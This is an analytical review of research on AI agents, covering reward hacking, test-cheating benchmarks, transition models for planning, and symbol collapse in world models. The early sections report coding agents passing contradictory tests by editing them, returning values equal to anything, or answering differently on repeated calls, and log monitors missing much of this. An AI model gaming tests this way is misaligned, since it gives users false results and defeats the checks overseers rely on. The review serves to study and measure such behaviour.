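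Zhong and colleagues describe a 1998 case in which an evolutionary algorithm had to find ways to land an aircraft in a simulator. It got a perfect score by applying a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded the force as zero. They also cite a 2024 study in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on simple tasks with exploitable rewards. In more complex tasks, these models sometimes altered their own reward function.

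### When the tests contradict the task

ImpossibleBench measures how often coding agents satisfy tests that conflict with the task. It uses 349 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects and 103 self-contained programming problems. Zhong and colleagues had a language model change the tests to contradict the written specification. If a function should return 4 for the input 2, one version of the test passes only if it returns 5. Another version keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one, so to pass both, the function would have to return 4 and 5 for the same input.

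The instructions told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. Zhong and colleagues therefore count every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks with a single wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the self-contained problems with a wrong test, but it worked on those without tools.

The agents used some ingenious methods to pass contradictory tests. GPT-5 wrote a value that counted as equal to any text it was compared with. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a program count how often a test had called it and give a different answer the second time. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly just edited the tests.

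"Cheating" may be too strong a word for some of these passes. In ordinary software work, developers can specify what they want more precisely in a test than in the written description, so an agent might reasonably follow a single odd test. This defence is weaker when tests contradict each other, but one published example isn't strictly impossible to pass. It requires an error message to match both "random_attr" and "prop", and a sensible message could mention both.

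The wording of the instructions had a large effect. On self-contained problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with looser instructions to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions were contradictory, because they told the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. But the rates were also above 85% with instructions that didn't ask the agent to pass the tests. GPT-5 could evidently recognise the conflict, and how it responded depended on the instructions.

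Changes to the harness also helped. On bug-fixing tasks with contradictory tests, letting models stop and call for a person lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero but worsened performance on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented models from editing them, but not from cheating in other ways. The repeated feedback that raised success on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% also raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

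Having another model read the logs is an imperfect safeguard. Two Claude models caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on bug-fixing tasks. In one case they missed, the agent had justified violating the specification as "backward compatibility", a plausible but poor reason.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The experiments also compare finished models, so they can't show that training on tests caused the behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks with tests of different quality.

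### Whether these links give words meaning

All these methods can improve tracking, but the four views disagree about whether they contribute to meaning. For Bender and Koller, a retrieved passage is more linguistic form, so a search engine would give their octopus more information without teaching it what the words mean. Feedback on outcomes might contribute more, because Bender and Koller allowed that tests pairing inputs with outputs could partly ground a learner able to interpret the tests. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would still require intentions. They argued that a model could at most intend to predict a token, but that claim is harder to defend for an agent whose training depended on whether it had saved a file.

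Training on outcomes matters most for Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, which holds that a history of success and failure in the world can give internal states the function of carrying information about it. Looking things up, by contrast, presupposes that the entries already have meaning. ImpossibleBench raises a difficulty for the theory, because training that rewards passing tests may select for information about the tests instead of the program's behaviour. On this theory, a bad test could therefore affect what an internal state represents, as well as how reliable the agent is.

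If meaning lies in relations between words, tools can add information that those relations leave out, such as which of two identical servers a report is about. Piantadosi and Hill could count this added information as a richer concept of the server, since they treat reference as one part of a word's role.

Harnad's test is whether the system itself can connect a word with the thing it refers to. In SayCan, a separate network produced the estimates from camera images, and the language model received no images. By that standard, the model's word "sponge" remained ungrounded even when the robot fetched one. LeCun's objection is more practical. Checking the result afterwards doesn't help if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

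## Giving agents an explicit model of what their actions do

A transition model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. An agent could use one to predict what deleting a file will do before deleting it. The transition model is an explicit world model if engineers build it as a separate component or have the agent make the prediction as a separate step.

### Planning with predicted states

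One round of planning has five steps:

1. **State.** The agent records the current state s, such as the contents of a web page.
2. **Candidates.** It lists the actions it could take.
3. **Prediction.** For each action a, the transition model T̂ predicts the resulting state, T̂(s, a).
4. **Score.** A function V rates how well each predicted state meets the goal.
5. **Choice.** The agent takes the action with the highest score, observes what really happens and starts again.

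In symbols, the agent chooses

a* = argmaxₐ V(T̂(s, a))

To look further ahead, it feeds each predicted state back into the model along with a further action.

Suppose a user wants a kettle by Friday for at most $40, including delivery. An order that misses either condition scores 0, and any other order scores the number of dollars left over.

| Order | Predicted result | Predicted score | Actual result | Actual score |
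|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A, free delivery | $32, Monday | 0 | $32, Monday | 0 |
| Seller A, express delivery | $38, Friday | 2 | $44, Friday | 0 |
| Seller B, free delivery | $39, Thursday | 1 | $39, Thursday | 1 |

The model used the usual express fee of $6, but seller A charges $12. The other five of its six prices and dates were right, yet the agent still chose an order that goes over budget. A $3 error in the price of the Monday delivery instead would not have affected the agent's choice. Planning favours actions whose predicted results are better than their actual results, so a model can be less safe than its average accuracy suggests.

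A model that gives probabilities can reduce this problem. If it gives the $6 fee a probability of p, the express order has an expected score of 2p, and the agent should choose seller B whenever p is below one half. The agent could instead open the checkout page to see the fee. Predicting is most useful when checking takes a lot of time or effort, or when the agent can't undo the action.

### Predictions in words

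The simplest design uses the language model as the transition model. In 2023 Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced RAP, short for "reasoning via planning", in which one language model both proposes actions and describes the state each would produce. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, it might predict that after the agent picks up the red block, the blue one is clear and the hand is full. A search program builds a tree of these predictions, explores the promising branches further and uses their scores to revise its rating of the first move. With RAP, a Llama model with 33 billion parameters did about a third better at producing plans than GPT-4 reasoning step by step without a search.

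WebDreamer, which Yu Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the idea to websites. For each promising click, a language model describes how the page would change and then rates how much closer this would bring the agent to its goal. On the VisualWebArena test, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from about 18% to about 24%. A search that tried out actions on the test websites reached about 26%, but on a real website an agent may be unable to undo some actions, such as placing an order.

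Some systems predict only one future. In the *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) prompts for a text-based household game, a language model reads the history and predicts the next few steps, and the agent uses this forecast to choose its action. A single forecast can reveal an obstacle, but it doesn't show how the results of two actions would differ, and the choice between the kettles depends on that difference.

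### Agents with an exact simulator

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better predictions are all these agents need by giving them an exact copy of their environment. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, push boxes around a grid, find their way through rooms and move objects with a robot arm. On each turn, an agent could try an action in the copy or take it in the environment itself.

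Most of the nine models did worse on average with the copy than when they didn't know about it. The exceptions were the GPT-5 models. Some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases. Llama models used it most but benefited little, and larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones. Qian and colleagues conclude that the models struggled mainly with deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it.

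Part of the loss may occur simply because each simulation uses up one of a limited number of turns, so an agent that simulates often has fewer real moves left. The models are also old by now, and the GPT-5 exception suggests that stronger ones might make better use of a simulator. But the experiment does show that accurate predictions aren't enough unless the agent uses them to decide what to do.

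### A second model that checks the first

A separate transition model can learn what actions do from recorded examples. Song and Cai (2026) combined one with a language model in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*. They worry that an agent might, for example, predict that a door will open, then plan its next moves as if it had, without checking.

Their tasks involve workflows, chains of tool calls, sharing out resources and repairing faults. The program represents each task as a network of items, and each item has a status, such as pending, completed or failed. The transition model has fewer than 100,000 parameters and learns from the true results of actions in 500 training tasks of each kind. At each step:

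1. The transition model predicts what each available action would change, whether the action is allowed, how risky it is and how much it would help.
2. The language model receives the most valuable and the riskiest actions with these predictions. It chooses an action and predicts the next state itself.
3. A program compares the two predictions. If they differ a lot, the language model has to reconsider.
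4. If the chosen action looks too risky, the language model has to consider safer ones.
5. The agent acts and observes the true new state.

The comparison uses the items that each model expects to change:

C = (number of items both expect to change) / (number of items at least one expects to change)

In one example, the language model predicts that items 3 and 7 will change, but the transition model predicts that only item 3 will, because item 7 still depends on unfinished work. C is then 1/2. But C doesn't depend on what an item changes to. If one model predicts that a save will be completed and the other predicts that it will fail, C is still 1, indicating full agreement, because both predict a change to the same item.

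The main results look impressive. "Wrong statuses" is the share of predicted statuses that didn't match the actual ones.

| Planner | Tasks completed | Long tasks completed | Wrong statuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, replanning after each step | 66.8% | 47.1% | 20.5% |
| Transition model alone, with tree search | 62.5% | 55.9% | 6.0% |
| Both | 83.8% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| Both, without the correction step | 77.2% | 64.7% | 10.8% |
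| Both, without the risk step | 78.2% | 66.7% | 8.1% |

Giving the language model only one kind of prediction helped much less. It completed 66.0% of tasks when it learned only which actions were allowed, and 70.3% when it learned only what they would change.

But there are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, to save money, Song and Cai replaced the language model with a program that imitates its choices and mistakes. They calibrated the program on five live runs of GPT-4o-mini on the workflow tasks, then adapted it to the other three kinds of task. Second, they tried six transition models with accuracies from 70% to 99.5%, and the combined system completed between 76% and 79% of tasks with each. Perhaps even a rough transition model is enough, or perhaps the imitation barely responds to how good the advice is.

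In the live runs, GPT-4o-mini completed every task of all four kinds with or without the transition model. Adding the transition model reduced the share of wrong statuses from 17.6% to 3.5% but used about 20% more tokens. The language model alone therefore often mispredicted what its actions would do, but this seems to have done little harm, probably because it saw the true state before its next move. However, the paper elsewhere gives live success rates of 75.5% and 79.5% for the workflow tasks, and the perfect scores may come from counting only completed runs. In a live test on a network of facts, success rose from 83.3% to 87.2%, but the combined system used about 75% more tokens.

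### Training for more consistent internal states

A third design changes how a network learns and adds nothing when the network is in use. Zhong and colleagues, whose networks learned taxi routes by predicting several turns ahead, added two terms to the usual loss:

L = L_tokens + 0.1 · L_latent + 0.1 · L_semantic

L_tokens penalises wrong guesses about the next K turns. The second term is, on average over the training data,

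L_latent = Σₖ ‖ ĥ(n, k) − h(n + k − 1) ‖²

where k runs from 2 to K. Here h(n) is the network's internal state after n turns, and ĥ(n, k) is the state from which it predicts the turn k steps ahead. The term compares this with h(n + k − 1), the state the network reaches once it has read the actual turns in between. A network that skips over an impossible street to reach the right destination should therefore incur a penalty. L_semantic pulls the predicted state towards the vector for the turn itself. Predicting internal states is also the idea behind LeCun's joint-embedding architectures.

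On routes through Manhattan, the results were:

| Measure | Next turn only | Eight turns | Eight turns, with the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Valid routes with random detours | 69.2% | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| Similarity of internal states at the same place | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Precision in treating the same place as one | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Precision in telling different places apart | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

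A perfect map would score 100% or 1 on every line. Compared with ordinary training, the method made the network somewhat better at recovering from detours but worse at telling different situations apart. All the networks were still far from having a reliable map.

These networks were small and learned to navigate, not to hold conversations or use tools. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the method could help with code and stories, where a model must track variables or characters, but they didn't test this. After training, they discard the layers that made the long-range predictions. The network then needs no extra computation to run, but an agent built on it would have no separate prediction to consult before deleting a file.

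### How quickly predictions go wrong

When each prediction builds on the last, errors add up as they do over a long task, but the agent gets no observations to correct them while it is predicting. Planners therefore usually look only a few steps ahead and plan again after each observation.

Song and Cai report error rates by step, counting both wrong statuses and forbidden actions. For the language model alone, the rate rose from 24% at the first step to 29% at the fifth and 39% at the tenth. With the transition model, it was 12%, 12% and 16% at the same steps. These figures come from the imitation of GPT-4o-mini, which Song and Cai calibrated partly to match its success on longer tasks. The figures also don't measure how quickly an imagined sequence goes wrong, because the planner observed the true state after every step.

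The forecasting test in *World Agent* comes closer, because the models lost most of their accuracy over the simulation when they were never shown the true state again.

### Testing a transition model

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey from April, propose three requirements for a model that predicts several steps:

- **Long-horizon coherence.** Its predictions remain useful for decisions over many steps.
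- **Intervention sensitivity.** When the action changes, the predicted future changes in a sensible way.
- **Constraint consistency.** Its predictions obey the rules of the domain. In software, for example, it shouldn't predict the result of a command that doesn't exist.

A model can meet one requirement and fail another. It might predict a coherent visit to a shop that ends with the same bill whichever delivery the agent chooses. To detect this, Chu and colleagues compare two plans that differ only at step k:

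COD(k) = E[ d(ẑ₁, ẑ₂) ]

COD stands for counterfactual outcome deviation, ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are the predicted final states, and d measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the task. If the model predicts the same bill and delivery date for free and express delivery, COD is zero.

When the action affects the outcome, a low score shows that the model ignores it. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model that predicted random bills would also score high. The predicted difference has to match the real one, so testers also need to know what each plan would have done. That is easy in software, where they can run both plans on copies of the same system.

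The survey's other measure is the share of tasks an agent completes when it uses the model's predictions to choose its actions. This is closer to what users care about, but it depends on both the quality of the predictions and the agent's ability to use them. Many of the agents in Qian and colleagues' experiment would score badly on it even though their simulator was exact. Chu and colleagues, who report no new experiments, say that most researchers still measure only single-step accuracy or overall success, without adding disturbances such as a network timeout or an unexpected pop-up.

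### When language training erased a world model's symbols

One argument for keeping the two models apart is that training on language might damage what a world model has learned from its surroundings. *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models* (Fang, July 2026) describes such a case. A network in a simple grid world represented each view of an object as one of 64 symbols. A scripted teacher then named the objects, correctly 70% of the time, and training on the names could change how the network assigned its symbols.

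In four of five runs, the network ended up using only about two of the 64 symbols, so later parts of the system could not distinguish most objects. Fang tried several standard remedies, such as lower learning rates and a reward for variety. These generally kept more symbols in use, but the network then named only about 9% of objects correctly, compared with 3% for guessing.

Fang's solution prevents the names from changing the symbols. A table counts which names occur with each symbol, so if symbol 17 has appeared eight times with "red cube" and once with "green cube", the table gives "red cube". When several kinds of object share a symbol, another program splits it. With 36 objects, the system named 97% correctly with splitting and 22% without it. None of 32 runs collapsed, but this is less surprising than it sounds because the rule that assigned the symbols was random and stayed fixed during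 training.

Fang's evidence is too narrow to support the conclusion that language training can't safely alter a layer of discrete symbols at all. It comes from one author, toy environments and six settings of one training method, with a script rather than a language model as the teacher. The training also seems to have done little to preserve distinctions that weren't needed for the names. A loss that also required the symbols to predict the next view might have preserved those distinctions. Robot models such as π0.5, which learn from language and movement together, show that combined training can work in systems of a different design.

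### Whether a separate model is worth having

A separate transition model learns from what actions actually did, and its mistakes may differ from the language model's, so a disagreement between them can reveal an error. Engineers can also retrain a small model quickly when a website changes. *The Mouth Is Not the Brain* (Niimi, 2026) argues for separation more broadly. In its system, one model learns about phones and a frozen GPT-2 writes the reviews. The first model learned, for instance, that an entry-level price is less plausible for a mid-priced Apple phone than for one from a minor brand. The reviews matched real ones slightly better than those GPT-2 wrote when a simpler network passed it the same product data.

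But a model that has learned which features go together can't necessarily predict what an action will do. Niimi's model could flag a cheap iPhone as suspicious without being able to predict what happens when an agent clicks "buy". Niimi also chose GPT-2 because it is weak, since a leading model might already contain an implicit world model that would obscure the effect. The experiment therefore can't show that a leading model would benefit.

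The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that an agent that reliably succeeds at long enough goals must already behave as if it knew what its actions do. The theorem doesn't specify how the agent should acquire this knowledge, so it is compatible with designs with or without a separate model. The practical evidence is less favorable to separate models. GPT-4o-mini completed Song and Cai's live tasks without one, and most of Qian and colleagues' agents did worse with a perfect one. A learned model also needs recorded transitions and a clear description of the state, which Song and Cai's tasks supplied but an ordinary website doesn't.

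For now, the case for a separate model seems strongest where mistakes can't be undone, the rules are stable and records of past actions are plentiful. For work on files, a copy of the folder may be better than a model, because the agent can run a command there and see what it deletes. But a copy can't show what people or outside services will do, such as what a seller will charge for delivery.

### A comparison at equal compute

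To decide between the designs, researchers would have to give each the same total budget for collecting data, training and running the agent. They could start from one strong language model and compare four versions:

- The model acts without a separate prediction step and spends its budget on longer reasoning.
- It predicts the results of several actions in words before choosing.
- It consults a separate transition model that has learned from recorded actions and their results.
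- It receives further training on those same records and then acts alone.

The comparison should include the language model retrained on the extra data. Otherwise, better results with the separate model might only show that the data helped. Some tasks should include actions that can't be undone, and some should change the rules after training. If the retrained language model did as well on all the tasks as the language model paired with the separate model, the separate model would be unnecessary. If the pair did better only after the rules changed, its advantage would be that it is easier to update.

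None of these studies makes that comparison, though others may have, since Chu and colleagues' survey alone covers more than 400 works. Song and Cai come closest. One of their planners, which had a second check but no transition model, completed 68% of tasks, compared with 84% for the combined system, and used more tokens per completed task. But these results also come from the imitation, which overstated token use by a factor of three to four, and no version of the language model was trained on the transition model's data.
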